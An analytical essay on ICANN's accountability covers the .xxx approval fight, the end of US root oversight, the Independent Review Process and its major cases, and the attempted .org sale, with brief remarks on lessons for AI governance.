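In March 2006 the GAC asked ICANN to make ICM's promises enforceable and reported that several members were "emphatically opposed" to the domain. In May the board voted 9 to 5 against the draft contract. Twomey objected to a clause that bound ICM to "all applicable law" because he feared that each government would expect ICANN to enforce that government's pornography laws. ICM dropped the clause and added independent monitors. But the directors then returned to the question of sponsorship and rejected the application on 30 March 2007 by 9 votes to 5, with Twomey abstaining.

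The majority said that ICM had not shown that a defined community supported it, and that approval could draw ICANN into policing content. ICM thought the second reason was circular. In its view, the board had misread the GAC as demanding that ICM enforce every country's pornography law, and had then rejected ICM because nobody could do that. ICANN had never asked the same of .com, which was full of pornography. Susan Crawford, one of the dissenting directors, argued that ICANN "should resist efforts by governments to veto what it does". She said governments that disliked .xxx could tell internet providers in their own territory to block it.

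ICM then brought the first case under the Independent Review Process (IRP), in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has followed its own articles and bylaws. In February 2010 they ruled two to one for ICM. The majority, Stephen Schwebel and Jan Paulsson, found that the board had accepted ICM's sponsorship in June 2005 and had departed from its documented policy by reopening the question. They compared this to inviting builders to bid for a job and changing the specifications after one has qualified. Cerf testified that the directors had meant to leave sponsorship open. The majority believed he sincerely remembered it that way, but gave more weight to what he and other ICANN officials had said in 2005. Dickran Tevrizian dissented, arguing that the two stages could overlap and that the ruling would let "any disgruntled person" second-guess ICANN.

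The majority, Schwebel and Paulsson, called government pressure "undoubtedly very influential" but were not sure it was decisive, because a board that had simply given in would have rejected ICM much sooner. That inference is weak, since a board anxious to look independent also had a reason to take its time. Elizabeth Williams, who had chaired the evaluators on sponsorship, testified that an open dispute with the United States would have badly damaged ICANN's credibility. If the department had refused to add an approved domain to the root, it would have shown publicly that ICANN did not have the final say.

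All three arbitrators agreed that their ruling was only advisory. The board nevertheless accepted the two main findings in a June 2010 resolution (ICANN, 2010), and on 18 March 2011 nine directors voted to approve .xxx. Reports differ on the other seven votes. eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011) lists three against and four abstentions, while the Internet Commerce Association's *ICANN Board Locks Down New gTLD Timeline, Approves .XXX Contract* lists four against and three abstentions.

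Governments had made a last attempt to influence the decision that week. GAC's *2011-03-18-ICM-1* (2011) stated that there was "no active support" for .xxx among its members and that some strongly opposed it. It also warned that national blocking might threaten the stability of the DNS. The bylaws required the board to consult the GAC before departing from its advice. Murphy's *How ICANN overruled governments on .xxx* (2011) reports that this consultation took ten minutes, and the resolution in ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) describes it as completed in good faith.

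In ICANN's *Rationale for Approving Registry Agreement with ICM's for .XXX sTLD* (2011), the directors argued that a lack of active support was not advice to reject, so approval did not contradict the GAC's advice. On blocking, they replied that governments already filtered parts of the internet and that nothing suggested .xxx would be different. On the first point they read the GAC's text correctly, but their argument relied on the GAC's failure to agree on a plain "no".

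European Commissioner Neelie Kroes then wrote to the US commerce secretary on 6 April, asking for talks among governments before .xxx went live. Only the United States could still intervene, and Murphy, in *Europe asked the US to delay .xxx* (2011), read the letter as an implicit plea for delay. Nine days later the Commerce Department told VeriSign, the company that maintained the root, to add the domain. Lawrence Strickling, who by then held Gallagher's old post, replied to Kroes that ICANN had "ignored the clear advice of governments worldwide" but that it would be wrong for the United States to reverse the decision alone. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya had said they might block the domain at home, according to Murphy's *Did Europe ask America to block .xxx?* (2011).

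Governments' formal powers were a poor guide to their influence in this dispute:

| Government | Formal power | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Could keep a domain out of the root | Asked for delay in 2005 and lobbied other governments; in 2011 disagreed but stood aside | A delay in 2005; .xxx entered the root in 2011 |
| GAC members jointly | Could give advice, which the board had to consider and give reasons for not following | Questioned sponsorship and enforcement; withheld support in 2011 | The board cited GAC concerns when it rejected .xxx in 2007, but approved it in 2011 |
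| European Commission | A voice in the GAC | Asked ICANN to reconsider in 2005 and sought US help in 2011 | No delay in 2011 |
| Australia | A voice in the GAC | Wrote of its "strong opposition" in February 2007 | Rejection a month later, though nobody has shown that the letter caused it |
| Any national government | Could restrict .xxx on its own territory | Three said they might | No effect on the domain's entry in the root |

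### The contract over the root

The department supervised the root through a contract with ICANN for record-keeping tasks known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions. When a registry asked to add or change an entry, ICANN checked the request and sent it to the department. Officials there confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures and then authorised VeriSign to publish the change. The department paid ICANN nothing for this work, but it could withhold approval or give the contract to someone else.

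ICANN was not guaranteed the contract. In March 2012 the department cancelled a tender because no bid met its requirements, and ICANN won the contract only in a second round later that year. After the .xxx dispute, the department had also proposed requiring ICANN to show that each new domain had consensus support. Domain Incite, a news site on the domain industry, pointed out that this would in effect give the GAC a veto, since the department could treat any GAC objection as proof that consensus was missing. The final terms were milder, requiring ICANN to show that interested parties had had a chance to comment and that the process supported the global public interest.

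Other states objected more to the United States being the only country with this power than to how it used it. An American official had to approve any change to the root entries for .br, .cn and .ir. The .xxx letter arrived shortly before a United Nations summit on the information society, where governments were preparing to attack US control, and it strengthened their case. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made the arrangement even harder to defend.

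In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. ICANN's participants spent two years developing a plan. The NTIA, which managed the contract, found in June 2016 that the plan met its criteria and confirmed on 16 August that it would let the contract expire.

The attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada sued in the last days of September. They argued that the handover gave away US government property without congressional approval and would leave the states subject to "ICANN's unchecked control" (UPI, 2016). The government replied that the states had known about the plan for months and had waited until the last moment. Industry groups and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told the court that an injunction would force the United States into a contract it no longer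 wanted (Next TV, *Judge Rejects AG Attempt to Block IANA Transition*, 2016).

The Register's *Transcripts* (2016) recounts that Judge George Hanks refused to stop the handover hours before it was due. The contract expired at midnight, and from 1 October 2016 the US government no longer had to approve changes to the root. In a written order quoted in Murphy's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (2016), Hanks found that the states had shown neither a substantial likelihood of winning nor a substantial threat of irreparable harm. The order dealt only with emergency relief and did not finally settle who owned the root, but Congress's auditors, by then called the Government Accountability Office, had concluded that September that the root was unlikely to be government property.

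### Whom US oversight protected

The states saw the contract as a protection for the public. Unlike ICANN's board, a federal department answers to Congress and the courts, and it could replace ICANN if the organisation performed badly. The cancelled tender of 2012 shows that the department was willing to use this power. The contract may also have deterred ICANN's board from making decisions it expected the department to block, though this would leave little evidence.

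The Internet Governance Project drew the opposite lesson from .xxx. It argued that no government is free of domestic politics, so a single government in charge of a global body will eventually use it for domestic purposes. The emails strongly support this argument. The department was responding to an American lobby, cited no rule that ICM had broken, and tried to hide its part. Its supervision also didn't protect ICM, which won its case through arbitration.

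But the United States did not dictate the result. Brazil and Denmark had raised objections before Gallagher wrote, a substantial minority of directors voted for ICM throughout, and .xxx eventually entered the root. The department's clear gain in 2005 was time, which its own officials and other governments used to build opposition.

On balance, the .xxx case supports the Internet Governance Project's view of US oversight, and the 2012 tender supports the states' view. In 2012 the department judged ICANN's performance against requirements it had published beforehand, whereas in 2005 it backed an objection to one applicant's business. If one country held the outside check on a body that issues credentials to AI agents, the same risk would arise, because developers elsewhere would have no say in how that country used it.

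### The Empowered Community

ICANN's participants gained new powers to replace the department's contract. Under the bylaws that took effect on 1 October 2016, a legal association called the Empowered Community can overrule the board on certain matters. Its five members are ICANN's bodies for internet addresses, country-code domains and generic domains such as .com, and its advisory committees for users and governments. The association has legal standing under California law to enforce its powers, a standing that the people who voted in 2000 didn't have.

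Four of the five members must agree, with no more than one objecting, to reject a budget or strategic plan or to dismiss the whole board. Three members, with no more than one objecting, can reject an ordinary change to the bylaws or remove a director whom the nominating committee chose. A member that chose a director can have that director removed without the support of the others. The board needs the approval of three members to change "fundamental" bylaws, which include the ones that create these powers.

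The Empowered Community first used its powers in 2017, when it approved a change to a fundamental bylaw so that a new board committee could handle requests to reconsider ICANN's decisions. It appears never to have rejected a budget or dismissed a board. This may be because the threat of such action leads directors to settle disagreements early, or because five committees with different interests can rarely act together in time.

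Its design also limits whom it can help. Registries and registrars have a large part in the body for generic domains, so some companies that ICANN regulates also help supervise it. Ordinary users are represented only through the At-Large committee, one of five members. An applicant in ICM's position has no seat and must still go to arbitration.

### Governments in ICANN since the handover

The handover left governments with more formal power as a group than they had in 2011. The GAC still cannot appoint a voting director, but the board now needs 60% of its members to reject advice that the GAC has adopted without any formal objection. Nine of 16 directors (56%) approved .xxx. Under the present rule, that would not have been enough if the GAC had adopted advice against it without formal objection, but a single government could have prevented this by objecting.

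The GAC is also a member of the Empowered Community, but it has no vote when the other members challenge the board for following the GAC's advice. Without this exception, governments could have helped defend decisions they had asked for.

These rules still applied when ICANN took applications for new top-level domains in 2026. Any single government could send an applicant a non-binding early warning, while the GAC as a whole could advise the board to refuse an application. Governments acting outside ICANN have not taken over its work either. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its 20-year review of the summit process and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, but the forum only hosts discussion and has no authority over ICANN.

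The United States is now one of more than 180 members of the GAC. It no longer controls entries in the root, but ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts and legislators still have power over it that those of other countries lack.

### Confidence inside and outside ICANN

Two political scientists, Jongen and Scholte, have studied whether people accept this arrangement. They surveyed ICANN's participants and, separately, members of elites outside it about their confidence in ICANN. Their follow-up article, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, draws on what they describe as a representative sample of 467 participants.

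On average, people rated ICANN about as highly as other global bodies, and average ratings varied little between regions, social groups, and sectors such as business and government. This counts against the suspicion that only Americans or only the domain industry believe in ICANN. But confidence was lower among people further from the core of the organisation, and many elites outside ICANN had never heard of it. Even among participants, many had only moderate confidence in it and some had little. Jongen and Scholte concluded that this kind of governance faces no threat to its existence but that its legitimacy "remains somewhat tenuous". A commentator on the industry site CircleID (2023) found that worrying at a time of geopolitical tension.

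These answers are good evidence of sociological legitimacy among participants. They suggest that registries, engineers and officials are likely to go on cooperating, which matters because ICANN can no longer rely on US government backing. They are weaker evidence that ICANN has a right to rule. People who lose faith in an organisation tend to stop attending its meetings, so a survey of participants will miss many of them. Some participants also earn their living from the system they are rating.

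The outside elites are a better test, but those who have never heard of ICANN can neither accept nor reject its authority. Most domain name holders have probably never heard of it either, though its rules bind them through their registrars.

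## The Independent Review Process for complaints against ICANN

ICM Registry got .xxx only after outside arbitrators ruled against ICANN's board under the Independent Review Process (IRP). Later applicants have used the IRP with mixed results. ICANN also offers two cheaper remedies, which people usually try first.

A request for reconsideration asks the board to look at a decision again. A committee of directors examines the request and recommends an answer, so the complaint often goes to members of the body that made the decision.

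The ombuds office handles complaints of unfair treatment, mostly by talking to the people involved, and cannot overturn a board decision. ICANN Ombuds Office's *FY 2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports 36 cases within the office's remit, 50% more than before. A quarter of them concerned unfair process and 22% uncivil language or behaviour. The office also reported that barriers to sharing power were undermining trust in ICANN's multistakeholder model.

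### How the IRP works

Companies, individuals and ICANN's own committees can file for an IRP, but only if the alleged breach of ICANN's articles or bylaws directly harmed them. This keeps out most ordinary internet users. A decision that slightly raises the price of every domain name costs millions of people a small sum each, but BTW Media points out that an IRP is not a class action. The process does not cover disputes about country-code domains, internet addresses or protocol settings.

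ICANN rewrote the IRP when US oversight ended in 2016. The marked-up bylaws that ICANN (2016) adopted that May show the old rules beside the new ones:

| | Old bylaws | Bylaws since October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct a panel reviews | The board's | That of the board, individual directors, officers and staff |
| Standard of review | Did the board avoid conflicts of interest, gather enough facts and use independent judgment? | The panel examines the dispute afresh and makes its own findings of fact |
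| Choice of arbitrators | One or three, under a method set by the body that administers the case | Three: each side picks one, and those two pick the third |
| Oral hearings | Lawyers' argument only, with all evidence in writing | Left to the rules of procedure |
| Effect of a ruling | Not stated | Binding, and enforceable in court |
| What a panel can do | Declare a breach and recommend that ICANN hold off in the meantime | Much the same |

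Under the new standard of review, called "de novo", the arbitrators decide for themselves whether ICANN broke its rules. Previously, they asked only whether the directors had gone about their decision properly. The one exception is for claims about the directors' fiduciary duties, where the panel must accept any reasonable business judgment the directors made, even if it disagrees.

Remedies, in the last row of the table, changed least, although they matter most to claimants. A finding that ICANN broke its bylaws is now binding on ICANN, but the bylaws give arbitrators no express power to award a domain or cancel a contract. A claimant who wins normally gets a new decision from the board that made the original one.

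ICANN pays the arbitrators and the administering body, and each side pays its own lawyers. A panel can shift costs onto a party whose claim or defence was frivolous or abusive. BTW Media notes that there is no consistent public record of what claimants spend on lawyers, which is probably the largest cost for most of them.

The bylaws also provide for a standing panel, a permanent list from which the parties pick their arbitrators. In 2014 arbitrators complained that ICANN had neither formed the panel nor explained why not. ICANN took more than a decade to create it, naming 12 members in September 2024. Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*, counted one African among them, with the rest from North America or Europe. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution, which administers the cases, says it now expects parties to choose from the list.

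Panel members serve fixed five-year terms, and ICANN can remove them only for causes such as corruption or fraud, so it cannot dismiss someone for ruling against it. However, ICANN's board confirms every panel member, so a claimant chooses an arbitrator from people ICANN has already accepted.

### DotConnectAfrica and .africa

Sophia Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, a Mauritian non-profit based in Nairobi, to run the .africa domain. The chair of the African Union Commission supported its plan in a 2009 letter, but the commission withdrew that support in April 2010 and invited bids from anyone who wanted its backing. DotConnectAfrica boycotted the bidding, claiming that the commission had already chosen the winner. The California Court of Appeal said in *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021) that no independent body had substantiated that claim.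 A South African non-profit now called ZA Central Registry was the only bidder and won.

ICANN required any applicant for .africa to have the support of 60% of the region's governments. DotConnectAfrica applied in March 2012 and relied on the 2009 letter even though the commission had withdrawn it.

In April 2013 the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) met in Beijing and advised ICANN to reject the application, without giving reasons. Its chair, Heather Dryden, later described the committee's approach as "creative ambiguity", meaning it left things unclear to avoid conflict. Under ICANN's rules, consensus advice from the GAC created a strong presumption against an application, and on 4 June the committee of directors in charge of new domains stopped processing this one. DotConnectAfrica asked for reconsideration two weeks later. The board's governance committee rejected the request on 1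 August, and in October DotConnectAfrica filed for an IRP.

ICANN signed a contract with ZA Central Registry in March 2014, while the review was still under way. It did so one day after DotConnectAfrica's lawyers had asked it to wait and, by their account, two days ahead of schedule. In May the arbitrators told ICANN to stop processing any application for .africa until they had ruled. ICANN also wanted its witnesses to give evidence only in writing, but the arbitrators required them to attend, reasoning that they could not judge whether directors had acted independently if nobody could question the witnesses.

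The arbitrators ruled for DotConnectAfrica on 9 July 2015. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015) sets out their finding that ICANN had broken its articles and bylaws. They found that the GAC had acted without transparency and given DotConnectAfrica no chance to defend itself, and that the board should at least have investigated before rejecting the application. They recommended that ICANN resume its evaluation and keep .africa out of the root in the meantime. They did not grant DotConnectAfrica's request for at least 18 months to gather government support. They also did not decide whether particular directors had conflicts of interest, since the finding on the GAC's advice was enough to settle the case.

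The arbitrators cost $403,467.08 and the administrative fees were $4,600. ICANN had to pay both, which meant reimbursing DotConnectAfrica $198,046.04, but each side paid its own lawyers.

The board accepted the ruling within a week and sent the application back to the evaluators who checked for government support. They found DotConnectAfrica's letters insufficient and asked about them. DotConnectAfrica insisted the letters were good enough and refused to supply new ones, even after ICANN offered it an extended evaluation. By then, apparently, all 55 states recognised by the African Union supported its rival. ICANN rejected the application again, and ZA Central Registry got .africa.

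### The waiver and judicial estoppel

DotConnectAfrica sued ICANN in Los Angeles in January 2016, although it could have filed a second IRP against the new rejection. Bekele explains in *Estoppel Blocks Courts, Not History* that DotConnectAfrica wanted damages for harm the IRP could not remedy.

The obstacle was a waiver in the application form. Everyone who applied for a new domain released ICANN from all claims over how it handled the application and promised never to challenge the decision in court. During the arbitration, DotConnectAfrica had used this waiver to its advantage, arguing that fairness required a more thorough arbitration because it could not sue.

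The arbitrators agreed and declared their rulings binding, although the .xxx panel had called its own ruling advisory under similar bylaws. They wrote that ICANN was "the steward of a highly valuable and important international resource", not an ordinary non-profit choosing its business partners. If applicants had no access to courts and the IRP was merely advisory, nobody could hold ICANN to its own rules. The arbitrators doubted that the senators who questioned ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, in 2002 would have been satisfied with such an arrangement.

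ICANN then used DotConnectAfrica's argument against it. Judicial estoppel stops a party from winning an advantage by telling one tribunal something and then seeking another advantage by telling a second tribunal the opposite. If the owner of a building got a tax cut by persuading a tribunal that it stood empty, for example, a court could refuse to hear the owner's claim that a neighbour had driven out the tenants. In California the doctrine has five conditions:

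1. The same party took two positions.
2. It took them in courts or in proceedings that resemble courts.
3. The first tribunal accepted the first position.
4. The two positions are totally inconsistent.
5. The first did not result from ignorance, fraud or mistake.

A judge can still decline to apply it when all five are met.

A trial judge ruled for ICANN on this ground in 2019, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the decision in September 2021. DotConnectAfrica had told the arbitrators that it could not sue, and then it sued. The trial judge found that its argument to the arbitrators had helped it win seven contested points, including the order protecting .africa, access to ICANN's documents, live witnesses, a fresh review of the facts and the award of costs.

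DotConnectAfrica replied that its statements to the arbitrators concerned the first rejection, while the lawsuit concerned what ICANN did after the ruling. The court answered that the waiver had covered everything throughout. CircleID (2021) presents DotConnectAfrica's argument that estoppel requires a party to have benefited from its earlier position, and that DotConnectAfrica never did. That is true of the domain, but it is hard to maintain about the arbitration, which DotConnectAfrica won and in which it recovered its share of the costs.

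The courts never ruled on whether ICANN had treated DotConnectAfrica fairly after 2015, or on Bekele's allegations of misconduct by ICANN's staff. The appeal court wrote that the arbitrators had found ICANN to have acted in good faith. But the passage in the arbitrators' declaration concerns only the positions that both sides took during the arbitration, so it does not clear ICANN's staff of misconduct.

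The appeal court also decided the case without settling whether ICANN's waiver is enforceable in general. An earlier trial judge had partly accepted DotConnectAfrica's challenge to the waiver before retiring. Even so, the result puts future applicants in a difficult position, because their best argument for a rigorous IRP is that they have no other remedy, and anyone who wins with that argument will find it difficult to go to court later.

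### Four other disputes

**.amazon.** Amazon, the retailer, applied for its own name, and governments in the GAC objected by consensus. The case closely resembled .africa. Amazon filed its complaint in March 2016, and in July 2017 a majority of the arbitrators found that the board had accepted the GAC's advice without using independent judgment. BTW Media puts the reimbursement at $163,045.51. The arbitrators sent the application back to the board, and Amazon eventually got the domain after long negotiations with the governments concerned.

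Dot Registry applied to run .inc, .llc and .llp on behalf of a defined community, a status that would have spared it an auction against rival applicants. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which ICANN had hired to judge community claims, rejected this one, and ICANN's board refused to reconsider. Dot Registry filed for independent review in September 2014 and won by two votes to one in July 2016. The majority found that the board had failed to exercise due diligence, according to ICANN's *Further Consideration of the Dot Registry IRP Final Declaration*. ICANN's staff had written notes in the margins of the supposedly independent evaluations, and the evaluators had included some of these notes in the final text, though Domain Incite reports no evidence that staff had coached them on scoring.

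In August 2016, ICANN's board accepted that Dot Registry had won. Bekele (2026), in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, says ICANN paid $235,000 but that "winning meant nothing" because Dot Registry never got the domains. The domains went to private auction in 2017, after the company apparently gave up on ICANN's procedures. Losing bidders in such auctions typically share the winner's payment, as Domain Incite explains, so Dot Registry may have received a good deal of money if it took part.

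The only figures here for the .persiangulf case come from Bekele. By her account, it lasted eleven years, cost more than $274,000 in panel fees and ended in January 2026, when the arbitrators dismissed it because the claimant, a company in Bahrain, had been dissolved since 2018. Her dates are slightly inconsistent, because she also says it was filed in the same year as the .africa case, which began in 2013. She may have confused it with another claim, by a company called GCCIX (2022). It would be unwise to base an argument about the IRP on this example.

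**.web** was the most valuable of the disputed domains and the subject of the longest dispute. In 2016 Nu Dot Co won it at auction for $135 million. VeriSign, which runs .com, had secretly supplied the money in return for a promise of the domain. The runner-up, Afilias, filed an IRP in November 2018, arguing that the hidden deal had broken the application and auction rules.

In May 2021 the arbitrators found that ICANN had acted unfairly by going ahead with Nu Dot Co without first deciding whether the deal was allowed. But they left that decision to the board, and refused to cancel the auction or give Afilias the domain. Afilias and Verisign both announced a victory. Afilias (2021) emphasised ICANN's breach, while Verisign's *IRP Panel Dismisses Afilias’ Claims to Reverse .WEB Auction* emphasised the claims that had failed. Afilias then asked the arbitrators to decide for themselves whether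 the deal was allowed, and in December they dismissed the request as frivolous.

ICANN's board then took 16 months to decide not to disqualify Nu Dot Co. Afilias's successor, Altanovo, filed a second IRP in July 2023. Under the bylaws, a panel should normally rule within six months of being formed. This panel was complete in March 2024 and had still not ruled in June 2026. In July 2026, Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root under its control, after the parties had settled on confidential terms. Murphy (2026), in *.web could be a huge payday for Verisign*, infers that Verisign paid Altanovo to withdraw, though neither company has confirmed this.

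| Dispute | Filing to main ruling | What ICANN had to pay the claimant | Ruling | Who got the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .africa | 20 months | $198,046 | For the claimant | Its rival |
| .amazon | 16 months | $163,046 | For the claimant, by a majority | The claimant |
| .inc, .llc, .llp | 22 months | About $235,000, according to Bekele | For the claimant, 2 to 1 | Winners of private auctions |
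| .web (first IRP) | 30 months | $479,458 in costs and $450,000 towards legal fees, according to BTW Media | For the claimant in part | VeriSign |

Adding ICM and Namecheap, a registrar that won part of its case over price caps, to these four brings the number of claimants who won a ruling against ICANN to six. Two of them, ICM and Amazon, also got what they had sought. This count covers well-known cases, and there seems to be no official tally of all cases. Claimants who settled in private may have done better than the count suggests, and it leaves out people who could not afford to file.

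### The IRP as a constraint on the board

The IRP is stronger than its low success rate suggests. DotConnectAfrica lost .africa because it had almost no support from African governments, and a fair evaluation in 2013 would probably have ended the same way. If the three arbitrators had awarded it the domain, they would have overridden the wishes of Africa's governments. Courts usually send unlawful planning decisions back to the planners for much the same reason.

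BTW Media makes the best case for the process by comparing it with public consultation. Someone who submits a comment gives the board an opinion that it can disregard, but a claimant in an IRP can prove that the board broke its rules. In the .africa case the arbitrators froze a contract that ICANN had already signed, obtained internal documents and made Dryden, by then the GAC's former chair, answer questions in person, none of which a comment period could have done. The panel, including the arbitrator ICANN had picked, ruled unanimously for DotConnectAfrica.

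The rulings may also have influenced ICANN's bylaws. The 2016 bylaws adopted several positions that ICANN had opposed in the .africa arbitration, such as binding rulings and a fresh review of the facts. They also explicitly allow claimants to challenge board decisions based on an advisory committee's advice. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), the board must publish its reasons for policy decisions and disclose when the GAC's consensus advice was a material factor. The board has a reason to write better minutes if it expects arbitrators to read them. Outsiders cannot know how often the prospect of review has changed a decision, because any disputes it prevented never reached arbitration.

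Delay is a more serious weakness than the limits on what arbitrators can order, because it favours whichever party prefers the status quo. In 2016, many people in the industry assumed that VeriSign wanted .web mainly to keep it from competing with .com. If they were right, ten years of litigation suited VeriSign almost as well as owning the domain. A small company with investors to pay could be better off losing in six months than winning after ten years.

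### Bekele, Mok and the lesson for AI

In February 2026 Chris McElroy, a veteran of ICANN's working groups, asked in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* what AI governance could use instead if ICANN's accountability had been "mostly performative". In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, rejected that description and argued that ICANN's accountability was flawed but real. He also doubted that internet governance and AI governance had much in common, since the internet needs a single system of names while most countries want a choice of AI systems.

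Bekele answered on 6 March that the IRP's record disqualifies ICANN as a model. She wrote that claimants spend millions of dollars on lawyers and gain nothing useful even when they win, and that doctrines such as estoppel block evidence of misconduct from ever reaching a hearing. She also accused ICANN of advising the African Union to join the GAC in order to oppose an African applicant. She argued that AI governance needs a new institution that can examine the conduct of staff as well as boards, guards against procedural traps, preserves evidence when a case closes and gives poorer countries a role in writing the rules.

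Mok replied the next day in the comments on CircleID that he had never proposed ICANN as a model and that he agreed with much of what Bekele had written. His point was that "at least civil society was included from the beginning" at ICANN, whereas companies and governments dominate decisions about AI. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which he called ICANN a "potential model". That post partly explains why she thought he was proposing ICANN as a model, but his 2026 article does not support that reading.

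Neither Bekele nor Mok is a detached observer. Bekele was the claimant in the first case on her list, and Mok sits on the committee that chooses half of ICANN's voting directors. Bekele's account of the outcomes is broadly right for .africa, .web and Dot Registry, but the .amazon case is evidence against it. One of her demands is also out of date, because IRP panels have been able to review the conduct of staff and officers since 2016, though that change came too late for her own case.

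Her strongest point is about procedural traps, and it applies to any private body. ICANN required applicants to waive access to the courts and offered them a review that could not compensate them. A company that issues credentials to AI agents could easily put the same waiver in its terms of service. The waiver would be much easier to defend if the replacement review could award damages and had to finish within a fixed time.

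Whether agent developers will need such a review depends on how easily they can go elsewhere. In a comment on McElroy's article, Mark Datysgeld argued that the domain name system is unusually open to capture because everyone has to use the same root, while anyone can copy an open AI model and run it independently. That is true of models, but agents also need access to websites. If most large sites came to trust a single issuer of credentials, a developer it refused would have about as little choice as an applicant for a domain.

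## The attempted sale of .org and the risk of capture

If any group has captured ICANN and bent it to its own interests, it is probably the registries that run existing domains. They deal with ICANN every year, collect money for it and help write its policies, while an applicant for a new domain usually deals with it only once. Critics saw signs of capture in 2019, when ICANN let the registry for .org, the domain many charities use, charge whatever it liked. But ten months later ICANN stopped the registry's owner from selling the registry to a private equity firm, which a captured body would be unlikely to do.

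### Signs of capture

Regulators rarely record a decision to go easy on a company, so the evidence for capture is nearly always indirect. In ICANN's case, the first place to look is its funding. According to Domain Incite, ICANN budgeted $161.1 million for its operations in the year from July 2026. Most of this comes from fees that registries and registrars pay, largely at a flat rate per name. Domain owners ultimately bear the cost, but the companies negotiate with ICANN. A flat fee gives ICANN a reason to want more names sold, but no direct reason to want higher prices.

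Registries and registrars also have seats on the body that makes policy for generic domains, and some people in the boardroom work for them. ICANN's *Minutes* (2024) record that when the board discussed .org prices in November 2024, one director and one non-voting liaison stood aside because registry operators employed them. This shows how close the industry is to the board, but also that ICANN has a rule for keeping such people out of the vote. Staff can also move to the industry, and those who hope to work for a registry may be reluctant to annoy it.

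The last sign is a contract that renews by default. A regulator that cannot replace a company has little to bargain with, even if its staff are honest. This is entrenchment more than capture, but the two can be hard to tell apart from the outside.

### The end of the price caps

VeriSign ran .org until ICANN held a competition for it in 2002. ICANN told bidders that price would be a significant consideration because so many of the domain's users were non-commercial. It chose the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the development of the internet. The Internet Society created a non-profit subsidiary, the Public Interest Registry (PIR), to run the domain.

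PIR's 2013 contract capped the wholesale price, which registrars pay, at $8.25 a year per name. The cap could rise by up to 10% annually from 2014. The contracts for .info and .biz had the same terms, and all three expired in June 2019. ICANN's staff proposed replacing them with the standard contract for domains added since 2012, which has no price cap.

*Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth, 2022) describes how ICANN decided to lift the price caps. Staff negotiated with the registries mostly by telephone and briefed the board at workshops in January and June 2019. Neither briefing has minutes, and the directors didn't vote. ICANN received more than 4,000 public comments on the three contracts, almost all of them against lifting the caps. In *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, California's attorney general, Becerra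 (2020), reported that more than 3,000 comments opposed lifting the .org cap and six supported it.

Many of the comments came from an online template written by the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain investors. Template letters are weak evidence of how strongly people feel, as they were in the .xxx dispute. But there were only six supporters, and the objections deserved an answer whoever had drafted them. ICANN signed the new contracts on 30 June. According to BTW Media, the contracts kept two weaker protections. Registries had to give notice of a price increase, and owners could first renew for up to ten years at the old price.

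### The Internet Society's deal with Ethos Capital

On 13 November 2019, the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a newly formed private equity firm, for about $1.13 billion. ICANN would have received none of the money, but PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent to a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. Clarivate, writing about its registrar MarkMonitor's work on .org names, notes that ICANN routinely approves such requests.

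PIR took in nearly $95 million in 2018 and passed about half of it to the Internet Society. The sale would have replaced that yearly payment with an endowment of about $1 billion. PIR would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt, borrowed to help finance its purchase.

Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's president until 2016, advised the buyer, Ethos, and Nora Abusitta-Ouri, a former ICANN vice-president, was one of its executives. Ethos's founder had also led the purchase of Donuts, which ran many of the newer domains, while at an earlier firm.

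The timing looked bad because ICANN had removed the price caps in June, and by November Ethos, which ICANN's former president advised, was buying a registry that was probably worth more without them. However, ICANN had begun negotiating the new contracts in May 2018, apparently before Ethos existed, and no public document shows that anyone at ICANN lifted the caps to prepare for a sale. The links do show that former officials could profit from what they knew about ICANN, which is a problem, though less serious than a conspiracy would be.

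Opposition started within days. A letter from 824 non-profits, including the Girl Scouts and the American Bible Society, urged the parties to stop the sale. Members of Congress, state charity regulators and ICANN's own At-Large Advisory Committee also raised concerns, and in January 2020 protesters took a petition to ICANN's offices in Los Angeles. EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) reports that Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of PIR's board, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process".

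PIR and Ethos found that people worried about prices, free expression and the use of their data, so they offered to add binding promises to the contract. Price increases would follow a fixed schedule until June 2027, and a new Stewardship Council could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and data. But PIR's board would have had to approve the council's members, and ICANN's directors later objected that the council could therefore "become captured by or beholden to" the registry's owners. Critics were making the same charge against ICANN.

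### The attorney general's letter

ICANN is a California charity, so the state's attorney general can investigate whether it is following its articles of incorporation and take it to court if it isn't. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, sent ICANN a subpoena in January 2020. On 15 April, two days before the board planned to decide on the sale, he wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval".

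Becerra argued that almost nothing was known about Ethos's investors or plans, that the debt could force cuts in a service the Red Cross and the World Health Organization relied on, and that ICANN had chosen PIR in 2002 because it would answer to non-commercial users. He also criticised ICANN for disregarding comments on price caps, and objected to the presumption that PIR's contract would be renewed, a presumption Ethos would have inherited. In a footnote, he cited an article arguing that ICANN was subject to regulatory capture. He ended by promising to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and non-profits.

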